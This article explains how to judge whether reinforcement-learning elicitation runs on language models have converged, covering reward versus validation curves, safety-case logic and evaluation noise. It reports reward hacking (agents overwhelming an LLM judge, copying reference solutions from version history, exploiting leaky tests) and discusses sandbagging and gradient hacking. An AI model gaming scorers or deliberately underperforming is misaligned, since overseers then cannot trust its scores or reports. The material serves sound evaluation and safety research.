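# Judging whether agentic reinforcement-learning fine-tuning has converged, from reward and validation curves

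## What does it mean to call an elicitation run converged?

An elicitation run is a fine-tuning run done to find out what a model could do with further training, rather than to make a product. Developers and outside evaluators test what language models can do, including things that could cause serious harm. For an open-weight model, testing the released version is not enough, because anyone can download the parameters and train the model further. Some evaluators therefore train it themselves on the kind of tasks that worry them, and report the final success rate as evidence of what a determined user could get the model to do.

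*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. OpenAI trained one version of the model to do biology tasks with a web browser. It trained another to solve capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles whose solution reveals a hidden string, with a browser and a command-line terminal. The resulting scores contributed to the company's decision to release the model.

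A low score from an elicitation run is reassuring only if more training would not have raised it much. Evaluators usually express this by saying that the run has converged. But "converged" can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one can be weak evidence for another.

### The training loop

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The evaluator needs a way to check results but doesn't need worked solutions. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems.

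1. The current model makes a group of attempts at the same task. Each complete attempt, from first action to final score, is an episode. For an agent with a terminal, an episode is a sequence of reasoning, commands and the output that the commands return.
2. A program gives each episode a reward, in the simplest case 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group. It subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation: advantage = (reward − mean) / standard deviation.
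4. The algorithm updates the weights so that the actions in above-average episodes become more likely and those in below-average episodes less likely. A clipping rule limits how far an update can push these probabilities, and a penalty term discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy.
5. Every so often the evaluator saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and measures its success rate on a fixed set of tasks that training does not use.

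Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts in a GRPO group succeed at a task. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only 1 of the 16 succeeds, its advantage is about +3.9. If none succeeds, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) notes that the advantages are also zero, and the update trivial, when all attempts succeed. GRPO therefore learns only from groups in which some attempts succeed and others fail. On a task that the model solves 1% of the time, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no success.

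The loop produces two curves. The training reward is the average reward of the episodes the model is currently training on. The held-out success rate comes from step 5 and is what an evaluator would normally report.

Runs can be long. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI's report on its reasoning models, says that the model R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. A run's RL compute is all the computation it uses, including generating the episodes, and is usually measured in GPU-hours. The recipe is everything the evaluator holds fixed as the run gets longer: the algorithm and its settings, the tasks, the reward, and the limits on the amount of text or number of turns in an episode.

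### Three claims under one word

An evaluator who calls a run converged may mean any of the following:

- **The run has stopped improving.** Over some stretch of training, any remaining improvement is smaller than a stated amount. Such a stretch is a plateau.
- **The recipe has reached its ceiling.** More steps of the same recipe would not raise the success rate appreciably, however many the evaluator added.
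- **No party with a stated budget could get more from the model.** This covers other recipes as well as longer runs.

To show that a run has stopped improving, the evaluator needs to state how large a gain they are ruling out, and needs held-out scores from several checkpoints, with enough attempts at each to rule out a gain of that size. A model that gains one percentage point per thousand steps looks flat to within two points over a thousand steps, but at that rate it would gain ten points over ten thousand. The claim covers only the interval that the evaluator measured.

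A plateau is not sufficient evidence that a run has reached its ceiling, because the recipe may be slow and scores could still rise with more training. Wang and colleagues summarise a fitted curve in which one parameter sets the ceiling and another sets how efficiently the run approaches it, and they note that people often conflate the two. Early in training, a slow recipe with a high ceiling and a faster one with a low ceiling can produce similar scores. Telling them apart takes a longer run, or a fitted curve that has already predicted later checkpoints correctly. Repeating the run with a different random seed also helps, since one run might have stalled by bad luck.

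The claim about a budget also covers changes to the recipe, such as one made during the R1-Zero run. DeepSeek-AI capped each answer at 32,768 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) until step 8,200, then doubled the cap to 65,536. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a significant jump in both performance and answer length at that step and attributes it to this change. An evaluator who had stopped at step 8,000 would have seen nothing in the curves to predict the jump. The example shows that changing a setting other than the length of the run could move the score at once, but it does not establish that the old recipe had a lower ceiling, because one run cannot show what the shorter cap would have yielded with more steps.

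Wallace and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own work and list several ways they may have fallen short of the model's maximum capability. Their training sets were fairly small and had gaps, with plenty of cryptography challenges but no real examples of previously unknown software flaws. Their agents had only basic tools, while other researchers had improved results by letting an agent delegate to subagents. Further pre-training on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out might also have supplied knowledge that reinforcement learning could not. A longer run with the same recipe would not have fixed any of these shortfalls, so the curve could be perfectly flat even if all of them were holding the model back.

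A single run holds the recipe fixed, so its curves are direct evidence only of whether the run has stopped improving and whether the recipe is near its ceiling. They contain no information about what happens when someone changes the recipe. An evaluator can get that information from more runs with different settings, but cannot try everything. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that even a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in learning rate, number of steps and algorithm, that the choice of training data has a large effect, and that exhaustive testing would take too much compute. They also find no general understanding of which configurations an evaluator needs to try and which are redundant. Evaluators have no standard procedure to follow, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight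 model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests from before release.

A claim that an elicitation run has converged has to state a budget. Without one, the claim is almost certainly false, because someone with unlimited money could collect far more data and train for far longer. Wallace and colleagues assume an adversary that has technical expertise and strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can gather training data in the dangerous domain, and can spend a seven-figure sum in US dollars on GPU time, but cannot train a model of gpt-oss's level from scratch. The budget's unit matters too. Casper and colleagues note that researchers measure the resources an attack requires in tokens, steps, compute or effort, and a model that seems to take a lot of resources to train by one measure may seem to take few by another.

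A budget can also make the evaluator's job easier. Suppose a recipe's ceiling is ten points above the last checkpoint, but reaching it would take a hundred times the adversary's resources. An evaluator who cares only about that adversary can reasonably ignore most of those ten points.

### What each error costs

An evaluator can stop training too early and understate what the model can do, or keep training after there is nothing more to gain. These errors have very different consequences when the result supports a safety claim.

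The relevant safety claim is an inability argument, which holds that a system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out its standard structure. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, designs proxy tasks that a system would need to be able to do to carry out the dangerous plans. The developer then has to show that the system fails these tasks even after fine-tuning, and separately that fine-tuning reliably elicits the ability to do them. The second requirement depends on the run having converged. If the run stopped while the model was still improving, the failure reflects incomplete training, and the developer has not met that requirement.

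*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which applies the same idea to cyberattacks, adds performance thresholds. The proxy tasks and thresholds are adequate only if a score below the threshold implies that the risk in question is of no concern. Suppose the threshold is 30%. If the model reaches 35% at some checkpoint, the evaluator can stop, because the inability argument has failed however much higher the score might have gone. If the model ends at 22%, the conclusion depends on whether more training could have added eight points. A properly measured elicited score is always a lower bound on capability. Using it as an upper bound takes further evidence, which the evaluator needs only to report that a model is safe.

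For open weights, the error is also hard to correct. Casper and colleagues contrast gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month, with a hosted OpenAI model that the company rolled back after outside testers found problems. If a longer run after the release shows that the first one stopped too soon, nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

Training for too long mostly costs money, but a model can also learn to exploit flaws in the reward, so that the training reward rises while real performance does not. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that more steps with a reward from a learned preference model may lead to this, and DeepSeek-AI used that reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of a later training stage. The evaluator can limit the damage by going back to an earlier saved checkpoint. Wallace and colleagues used a separate set of security challenges, Cybench, to decide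 when to stop, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final measurement. This practice is usually called "early stopping", which is misleading here because it means stopping once held-out performance no longer improves. It ends training too soon only if the evaluator mistakes a pause or a noisy dip for the end of improvement.

The more serious drawback of training too long is probably that, with a fixed compute budget, extending a flat run leaves less compute for trying a longer context limit or a different set of tasks. The extension strengthens the evidence that the recipe has reached its ceiling, but not that other recipes would do no better. Even so, an evaluator who plans to report that a model can't do something should accept a fair amount of wasted training to avoid stopping too soon.

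### When elicitation bounds risk

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gives the most detailed treatment of what an elicited score can establish. It defines elicitation as a procedure that puts an upper bound on how well a model might perform in deployment, and distinguishes two versions. Human-bounding elicitation covers what a human adversary could get out of the model by fine-tuning it or building tools around it. Generalization-bounding elicitation covers dangerous behaviour that something in the model's deployment inputs might unlock, for instance if the model had deliberately underperformed in the test. An elicitation run on open weights is mainly an attempt at human-bounding elicitation.

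Redwood Research argues that such a bound requires a red team with at least as much labour and skill as the people it stands in for. A team of 100 full-time contractors plausibly outmatches the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists, and it can use the same published research. But no red team outmatches the whole machine-learning research community, whose methods keep improving after the test ends. The essay suggests that a developer can either forecast this improvement or repeat the evaluation periodically as methods advance. Repeating the evaluation works well if the model stays on secure servers, where the developer can react to a bad result. With open weights, the developer can still repeat the evaluation but has few ways to act on the result, so the claim depends more on the forecast and on the budget it originally specified.

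The essay also warns against blaming every failure of elicitation on a scheming model. Other writers had stressed gradient hacking, in which a model strategically interferes with its own training. Redwood Research worries more about "boring failures" and calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". It discusses these failures mainly for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate demonstrations, but holds that most of the same pitfalls apply to reinforcement learning.

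One is poor sample efficiency. Good demonstrations are expensive, and a developer who can afford only a few may not be able to bring out the capability. In reinforcement learning, the scarce resource would be tasks that can be scored reliably and that the model solves at least occasionally. With too few of them, the held-out curve may rise so slowly that it looks flat.

The best strategy for a model may also differ from a human one. The essay cites agents on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, that called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human participants did. Reinforcement learning has an advantage here because the model can discover such strategies itself. But the space of strategies may be too large to search, and a run that never finds the good ones can reach a real plateau well below what the model could do.

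Training may also fail to converge. Redwood Research imagines a model that carries an internal state forward over long periods and has learned, by generalising from shorter tasks, to keep learning on the job for a month. Training this model directly on month-long tasks might not work, because the standard methods for training such architectures have trouble with very long sequences. In that case, the model would have an ability that the developer's training could not elicit. The essay presents this case, like most of the others it lists, as a possibility without measurements.

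It proposes an empirical stress test in which researchers deliberately train a model to hide an ability, apply the elicitation procedure, and see whether the ability comes back. Success is decent evidence that the procedure can recover that kind of skill. It doesn't show that the procedure has elicited everything the model can do, because researchers can only hide an ability that they already know how to produce. Redwood Research accepts some remaining underperformance if the developer leaves a safety margin between the measured capability and the dangerous level. The margin needed depends partly on how much further improvement the evaluator has been unable to rule out.

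## What do the reward and validation curves measure?

The algorithm scores every training episode, so an evaluator gets the training reward without running extra episodes. Measuring the held-out success rate takes additional episodes, so evaluators do it less often. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models on mathematics problems for up to 100,000 GPU-hours and measured held-out success every 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems. Although the training reward curve has far more points, it can mislead an evaluator about convergence because the reward depends on several things besides the model's ability.

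### Why training reward is not a fixed yardstick

In the batch for a given step, let w(x) be task x's share of the episodes, and r(x) the average reward that the model currently earns on task x. Then:

training reward = Σ w(x) · r(x)

The change between an earlier and a later step splits exactly into two sums:

change = Σ w_old(x) · [r_new(x) − r_old(x)] + Σ [w_new(x) − w_old(x)] · r_new(x)

The left sum is the model's improvement on the old mix of tasks, which the evaluator wants to know. The right sum comes from the change in the mix and can be positive or negative.

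Many recipes deliberately change the mix of training tasks, because the algorithm learns nothing from a task that the model always solves. Khatri and colleagues permanently drop a problem once the model's pass rate on it reaches 0.9. Suppose that the model solves 80% of the easy tasks, which make up 40% of the pool, and 20% of the hard tasks, which make up the rest. The training reward is 0.44. After some training, the model solves the easy tasks 95% of the time and the hard ones 44% of the time, so its success rate on the original pool has risen 20 points to about 64%. But the reward curve is flat, because the rule has removed the easy tasks and the success rate on the hard ones is also 0.44.

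Some training methods keep the reward curve flat by design. The algorithm in *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (2025) adjusts the difficulty of the training problems to hold the average reward near a target. With a target of 0.5, the reward stayed near 0.5, and the model was more accurate throughout training than with a target of 0.2 or 0.8.

Filtering inside a batch has a similar effect. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on two large models it trained as agents, describes a sampler that discards every group in which all 16 attempts pass or all 16 fail. If the log averages only the remaining groups, a task disappears from the average once the model solves it on all 16 attempts. An evaluator therefore needs to know whether the average includes the discarded groups.

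The mix can also make the reward look too good. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) compares training methods that give the model varying amounts of a teacher's guidance on each problem. More guidance makes the problem easier and raises the expected reward, so the level of the training reward reflects how hard the curriculum is at that step. For a fair comparison, the experiment measures validation performance without guidance.

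The training reward is easier to interpret when the problem pool is fixed and unfiltered. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes a run on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, in which every step drew 128 problems without resampling. Training accuracy rose from 0.071 at the first step to 0.413 at step 50, and levelled off at 0.50–0.54 after about 150 steps. The checkpoint with the best validation accuracy came from step 460, where training accuracy was 0.503. The model may have kept improving for about 300 steps after the training curve flattened, or the late peak may be luck, since the highest of many noisy measurements can fall anywhere on a plateau.

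The meaning of an average reward also depends on the scoring rule. Khatri and colleagues give +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so an average reward of 0 means a success rate of 50%. If the rule gives partial credit, the average reward can't be converted to a success rate. In *PIPer* (2025), which trains models to write scripts that set up software projects, the reward runs from −1 for a malformed script to 1 for a perfect one. The untrained model scored close to zero on validation because it got the format right and almost nothing else. On some coding tasks, *MiMo-V2.6* multiplies the test result (0 or 1) by two quality scores, and elsewhere it subtracts a penalty from the reward for successful episodes that run long. Under such rules, the reward can rise because the code gets tidier or the episodes get shorter, while the share of tasks solved stays the same.

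Researchers also sample from the model differently in training and in testing. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a temperature of 1.0 for training in its coding-agent runs and 0.7 for evaluation. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. Training needs variety among the attempts in a group, while a test is usually meant to show the model's best behaviour. Because of this difference in sampling, the two curves would differ in level even on identical tasks.

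For these reasons, an evaluator shouldn't infer much from the gap between the curves. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that validation reward was lower than training reward on average, and calls this consistent with overfitting to the training tasks. It is, but validation reward in the same run also rose from 0.022 to a best value of 0.581 at step 430. A better sign of overfitting is a validation curve that stalls or falls while training reward keeps rising on an unchanged mix of tasks.

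### Two kinds of held-out task

Held-out tasks vary in how closely they resemble the training tasks. Khatri and colleagues set aside 1,000 random problems from their training dataset. Success on these problems is in-distribution validation, which measures how well the model does on new examples of the same kind. They also tested the model on separate benchmarks such as AIME-24, a set of competition problems. Researchers usually call these downstream benchmarks and use them to measure whether the gains carry over to different tasks.

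Some cases are intermediate, especially for agents. Du and colleagues trained on one collection of software-repair tasks and tested on another, SWE-bench Verified, that shared no repositories with the first. *MiMo-V2.6* varied the harness, the program that gives a model its tools and manages its context. In three harnesses that the model had never trained in, its average success on a coding benchmark rose from about 50% to 66% during training.

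In-distribution and downstream curves can lead to different conclusions about whether a run has stopped improving. Khatri and colleagues found that runs with smaller batches stagnated early on downstream benchmarks even as in-distribution validation continued to improve, and that larger batches avoided this. They report that the two measures were correlated across their experiments, but don't claim to have fully characterised generalisation. Sampling error could account for some of the downstream results, since the AIME-24 benchmark has only 30 problems.

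It is better to plot both in-distribution validation and a downstream benchmark than either alone. The tasks that matter for a safety claim are the ones a real adversary would attempt, and these are rarely a random sample from the training set. An evaluator who watches only in-distribution validation may therefore keep training for gains that don't carry over to those tasks. With only a downstream benchmark, the evaluator may see a plateau and conclude that the model has reached its limit, when a larger batch would have improved it further. If in-distribution validation is still rising while the downstream curve is flat, the model is still learning, and the evaluator should suspect the training recipe before drawing conclusions about the model.

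The held-out curve can also move for reasons unrelated to the model. In one run by Du and colleagues, validation reward fell from 0.556 to 0.150. Only 60 of the 172 episodes had reached the scoring stage, and the researchers traced the fall to a fault in task setup. In another experiment, they had scored an attempt as zero whenever the harness crashed. Counting only the tasks that ran moved the results by 0.6 to 5.2 percentage points, as much as many of the gains an evaluator would be looking for. Formatting errors can have a similar effect. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), Hao and colleagues found that when training on multi-step tool use appeared to collapse, the model still had the underlying ability, but faulty control tokens and formatting hid it.

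### Reward from a faulty scorer

The reward can also rise because the model has learned to exploit a flaw in the scorer, which researchers call reward hacking.

*Gaia2* (2026) introduces a benchmark for agents in simulated environments and describes training an agent with the benchmark's own verifier as the reward. Success on its search tasks requires only one write action, and a language model judges part of the result. The agent learned to fill that action with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to pass wrong answers. The researchers then added a check on the output's style, which stopped the exploit in follow-up experiments.

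A held-out set doesn't protect against this if the same scorer marks it. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) reports that training and validation rewards rose together, and treats this as evidence that the gains were not confined to the training prompts. But one language-model judge produced both curves, and the paper acknowledges that it has no independent measure of the judge's reliability. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes coding agents that passed the tests by using the reference solution, which they found in the project's version history or in leftover copies of the code. They did this in both training and evaluation episodes on SWE-bench Verified, so the benchmark score could have been inflated too.

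The reward and validation curves diverge when the held-out scorer doesn't share the training scorer's flaw. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on unreliable scorers, includes an experiment with leaky unit tests in which the training reward rose by 8.37 while held-out accuracy changed by only 0.20.

A flawed scorer can inflate a model's score, which in a safety test errs on the side of caution. It can also make a run level off too early, because the model learns to exploit the scorer instead of learning the task. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained the same kind of model against two judges and measured the results with a panel of stronger judges. The weak judge agreed with the panel on 76–82% of answers and the strong judge on 92%. The model trained against the weak judge peaked at step 200 with a score of 0.293, while the other was still improving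 at the final checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. An evaluator who used only the weak judge could have concluded that the model had learned all it could by step 200. These were written answers to medical and science questions, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents.

Developers can reduce the problem. Before training, Xiaomi had a dedicated agent search the environments for exploits, and repaired the environments until the agent found no more. During training, a grader set the reward for confirmed cheating to zero, and *MiMo-V2.6* reports that such cases stayed below 2% of episodes. That figure excludes exploits the grader missed. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that keeps a second score, from experts or from a judge not used in training. The system withdraws an environment for human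 review if the training judge's reward rises while the second score stays flat.

### Reading the two curves together

The table assumes that the evaluator has enough attempts to tell a rise from noise, which takes some care to establish.

| Training reward | Held-out success | Likely explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | The model is still improving, or it is exploiting a flaw that both scorers share | Read a sample of successful episodes and rescore them by another method; if they hold up, keep training |
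| Rising | Flat | Exploitation of the training scorer; overfitting; an easier task mix; better formatting or more partial credit | Measure plain success on a fixed sample of training tasks, with the test's sampling settings and an independent scorer |
| Flat | Rising | The recipe is dropping solved tasks or moving to harder ones | Keep training, and track success on a fixed sample of the original tasks |
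| Flat | Flat | The run has stalled; few groups are mixed; the tasks have become too hard; the environment is failing; progress is too slow to see on this axis | Count mixed groups and failed episodes, then replot against the logarithm of compute |

Only the row with both curves flat suggests convergence, and even there, under most of the explanations the model could still improve. For example, *MTSQL-R1* (2025) trained a model to query databases over several turns of conversation, moving from easy to hard tasks. Test scores rose substantially during the easy and medium stages, then levelled off as the tasks became harder and successes rarer. Adding rewards for intermediate progress helped the model continue improving.

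Testing the model on a fixed sample of training tasks removes most of the ambiguity about why training reward rose. The task mix, scoring rule and sampling settings stay constant, so a change in the result has to come from the model, sampling error or a fault in the environment. If success on the fixed sample rises but held-out success doesn't, the model is overfitting to those tasks. If neither rises, the gain in training reward probably came from a change in the task mix or scoring. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) follows a related practice, plotting separate curves for validation accuracy, the average reward of the selected questions and the share of groups with identical rewards.

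### The horizontal axis

Progress in reinforcement learning often slows as a run goes on, so the choice of axis affects whether a curve looks flat. Consider a log-linear curve, on which the success rate rises by the same amount with each doubling of the number of steps. If it gains 3 points per doubling, the gain between steps n₁ and n₂ is:

gain = 3 × log₂(n₂ / n₁)

A score that rises 3 points with each doubling of training steps gains 3 points from step 100 to step 200, but only 3 × log₂(1000/900), or about 0.46 points, from step 900 to step 1,000, and about 0.22 from step 1,900 to step 2,000. These intervals have the same width on a linear axis, so the curve appears to level off even though the gain per doubling is constant. Sampling error would easily hide a gain of half a point. An evaluator who compared only the checkpoints at steps 900 and 1,000 would probably call the run converged,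 although another thousand steps would add 3 points.

On a logarithmic step axis, the same curve is a straight line, and a bend towards the horizontal means that each doubling of the steps brings a smaller gain than the one before. The last hundred steps of a 1,000-step run cover only 15% of a doubling, so they can establish little. Comparing step 1,000 with step 500 is more informative than comparing it with step 900.

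The evaluator also has to choose a unit for measuring the length of training. Steps are the most common unit but the least comparable between runs. A step contains 768 episodes in most of the experiments by Khatri and colleagues and about 25,000 in *MiMo-V2.6*, so 30 steps in *MiMo-V2.6* use as many episodes as nearly 1,000 steps in those experiments.

Counting episodes corrects for batch size, but not for episode length. In one of the runs by Du and colleagues, the average response roughly doubled, from 43,500 tokens to 90,900, mostly because the agent took more turns. Counting tokens corrects for length, but leaves out the time the agent spends waiting for its commands to run and any computation used for scoring. Scoring accounted for 12.7% of the cost of training Xiaomi's larger model.

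GPU-hours include all of the GPU time and are the natural unit for a claim about a budget, but they also depend on the hardware and the quality of the engineering. Du and colleagues ran the same training setup in two ways for 7.5 hours each. The trainer completed three steps when it had to wait for a full batch of episodes and seven when episodes arrived continuously. Part of the difference came from faster GPUs, but after correcting for that, they still estimate 1.9 hours per step for the first method and 1.0 for the second. An evaluator with an inefficient setup could therefore use up a GPU-hour budget at a training step that a more competent adversary would reach with half the budget left.

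If the number of tokens per step stays constant, switching a logarithmic axis from steps to tokens only shifts the curve sideways, because log(k × n) = log k + log n. The curve's shape changes if the number of tokens per step changes during the run. Suppose a model gains 3 points with each doubling of steps, and its episodes lengthen in proportion to the number of steps. Total tokens then grow with the square of the steps, so doubling the steps quadruples the tokens, and the model gains only 1.5 points per doubling of tokens. Both plots are accurate, but the progress of an agent that learns to take more turns will seem to slow down more on a token axis than on a step axis.

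For an elicitation run, the horizontal axis should use the same unit as the budget in the claim. Xiaomi plots the score on a software-engineering benchmark against cumulative cost in dollars. Its larger model improved from 58.4 to 72.6 for $2.6 million, within the seven-figure budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed for a capable adversary. The evaluator should also record steps, episodes and tokens, so that others can compare the run with another or repeat it on different hardware.

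## When can a noisy success rate be called flat?

A held-out success rate is measured on a limited number of attempts, so it would vary between checkpoints even if the model stayed the same. Before calling a curve flat, an evaluator has to know how large this chance variation is and how large a real gain it could hide.

### The error of a success rate

Suppose the evaluator draws n tasks from a large pool and makes k attempts at each. At a given checkpoint, the model solves task i with probability pᵢ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates two kinds of luck in the resulting score. The evaluator may have drawn easy tasks, and how much this matters depends on B, the variance of pᵢ across the pool. The model may also have been lucky in its attempts, and here the relevant quantity is W, the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Repeated attempts average out only the luck in the attempts:

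standard error = √[(B + W/k) / n]

If each attempt scores 0 or 1, then B + W = μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average success rate. (The average of pᵢ² is μ² + B, so W = μ − μ² − B.) With one attempt per task, the standard error is therefore √[μ(1 − μ)/n]. For 100 tasks and a 40% success rate, the standard error is √(0.24/100), or 4.9 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from about 30% to 50%.

Extra attempts per task reduce the standard error only to a limited extent. If W is 0.12, B is also 0.12. Eight attempts per task then reduce the standard error from 4.9 points to 3.7, and no number of attempts can bring it below 3.5 with only 100 tasks.

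### Comparing checkpoints on the same tasks

For a training curve, the evaluator mostly cares about the change between checkpoints. If every checkpoint faces the same tasks, an easy draw raises all the scores together and largely drops out of the comparison. Miller's formula for the difference between two checkpoints is:

standard error of the difference = √[(D + W₁/k + W₂/k) / n]

W₁ and W₂ are the within-task variances at the two checkpoints. D is the variance, across tasks, of the true change in pᵢ. It is zero if pᵢ changed by the same amount on every task, and it should be small for neighbouring checkpoints because the same tasks tend to be hard for both.

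If the evaluator's claim is only about these n tasks, D drops out as well, and each score has an error of √[W/(nk)]. In the 100-task example, this error is 3.5 points with one attempt per task and 1.2 points with eight. The difference between two checkpoints has an error of 4.9 points with one attempt and 1.7 with eight.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that began from the same checkpoint. An analysis that ignored the shared tasks found no meaningful difference between the runs. Comparing them task by task gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5. In this comparison, the error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the error from variation between attempts.

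For a claim about similar tasks in general, such as those an adversary would attempt, the formula has to include D again. It may also need a correction for related tasks, because several security challenges from one competition, for example, carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Miller found that this correction roughly tripled the standard error on a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage.

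With a fixed number of episodes, adding tasks is always at least as good as adding attempts, since W/(nk) depends only on the total number of episodes and the other terms shrink as n grows. Repeated attempts are useful when evaluators have run out of tasks, as agent evaluators often have. Even with plenty of tasks, the evaluator needs at least two attempts at some of them to estimate W. The estimate should come from the results on individual tasks. Wang simulated five attempts at each of 100 tasks with a 50% success rate, and found that estimating the noise from the spread of the five overall scores instead gave an estimate with about 500 times the variance.

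Khatri and colleagues used 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems. If W were also 0.12 in that design, the error would be 0.27 points, less than a quarter of the error in the eight-attempt design. But each evaluation takes 16,000 attempts instead of 800, and few evaluators could run that many with agents whose episodes last dozens of turns.

### How much do agent scores vary between reruns?

The best measurements come from Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three models in two harnesses at two temperatures, running each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Across the combinations, the gap between the highest and lowest of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. On 500 tasks, a standard deviation of 1.5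 points implies a W of 0.015² × 500, or about 0.11, so the 0.12 in the example is realistic for a coding agent.

Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks its most likely next token, doesn't remove this noise. Bjarnason and colleagues still found standard deviations of up to 1.8 points, because the software that runs the models is not fully deterministic. Two attempts at the same task would start with identical text, then differ by a word, issue different commands and sometimes end with opposite results. Results at temperature 0 may also not reflect how an agent performs at its usual temperature. One agent's average success rate was 31.4% at its usual temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0.

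Bjarnason and colleagues use these standard deviations to calculate how many times an evaluator needs to run the benchmark. At the median noise level, an evaluator needs nine runs per agent, or 4,500 episodes, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 runs.

Scores vary by a similar amount between runs for other kinds of agent. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026), ten reruns of five models gave fairly stable scores on single-turn tool use, but scores on multi-turn tasks deviated by up to about 3%. Using a language model to judge the episodes adds more noise. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) found standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.2 points when two models repeated all the tasks, and 0.8 and 0.95 points when the same judge rescored the same recorded episodes.

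Agreement between reruns can also be misleading. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks that involve operating a desktop computer. The model got full credit on 42 tasks in every run and never got it on six others, so its score, about 91%, had a standard deviation of only 1.8 points between runs. But a different sample of 50 tasks could easily have moved the score by 4 points, which is the standard error for a success rate of 91% on 50 tasks. The spread between reruns doesn't include this variation, because every rerun uses the same tasks.

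### How much do results vary between training runs?

Evaluators usually study the checkpoints of a single run. A second run with a different random seed produces a somewhat different model, because the seed changes things like the order of the training tasks and the attempts sampled during training. Running more evaluation attempts per task doesn't reduce this variation.

Researchers working on games and simulated robots faced this problem long before those training language models did. According to Bjarnason and colleagues, Agarwal and colleagues showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) that the move to benchmarks that need more computation had led researchers to judge methods on too few runs. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark of eight simulated control tasks, for example, the confidence interval on two tasks was wider with 20 seeds than with three,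 because the three runs happened to give similar results.

For language models, the spread between seeds is often small when researchers average scores over several benchmarks. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained two models with GRPO on three seeds each, and the average over six mathematics benchmarks had a standard deviation of about 0.45 points. A similar experiment in *QLPO* (2026) with five benchmarks gave standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.7 points.

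Scores on single benchmarks vary more. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), in which AI coding agents try to improve a small model, reports standard deviations across three seeds that are mostly between 1 and 3 points and at most 6.9. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compares three nearly identical RL runs of an 8-billion-parameter agent. On benchmarks with 50 to 127 tasks, the results varied by 2.7 to 5.3 points, and the paper attributes most of this to evaluation noise. That is plausible, since benchmarks of that size would have errors of 3 to 5 points with a W of 0.12 and one attempt per task.

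Some training methods are much less stable than others. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) trained a small model on a tool-use dataset with three methods, using three seeds for each. Two methods varied by at most 1.6 points across seeds, while the third ranged from 68.4% to 83.2%. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model, two runs ended near 76% and the third at 68.7%. An evaluator who had made only the worst run would have underestimated the model by about 8 points, and might still have seen a flat curve.

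*LODESTAR* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning in a question-answering system, separates the effect of the seed from other randomness in training. Repeating a run on identical data moved the final score by 0.1 points, while changing the seed that orders the training questions gave a standard deviation of 0.54 points. An evaluator who repeats a run with the same seed may therefore underestimate how much results vary across seeds.

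A narrow confidence interval from one run can be wrong for the same reason. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) fine-tuned a model on training sets of four sizes. With one seed, the error rate on 1,000 test items fell from 4.9% to 3.5% as the training set grew, and one of the steps between sizes was statistically significant. With three new seeds, the average error rate was about 4% at every size, so the original trend came from the seed.

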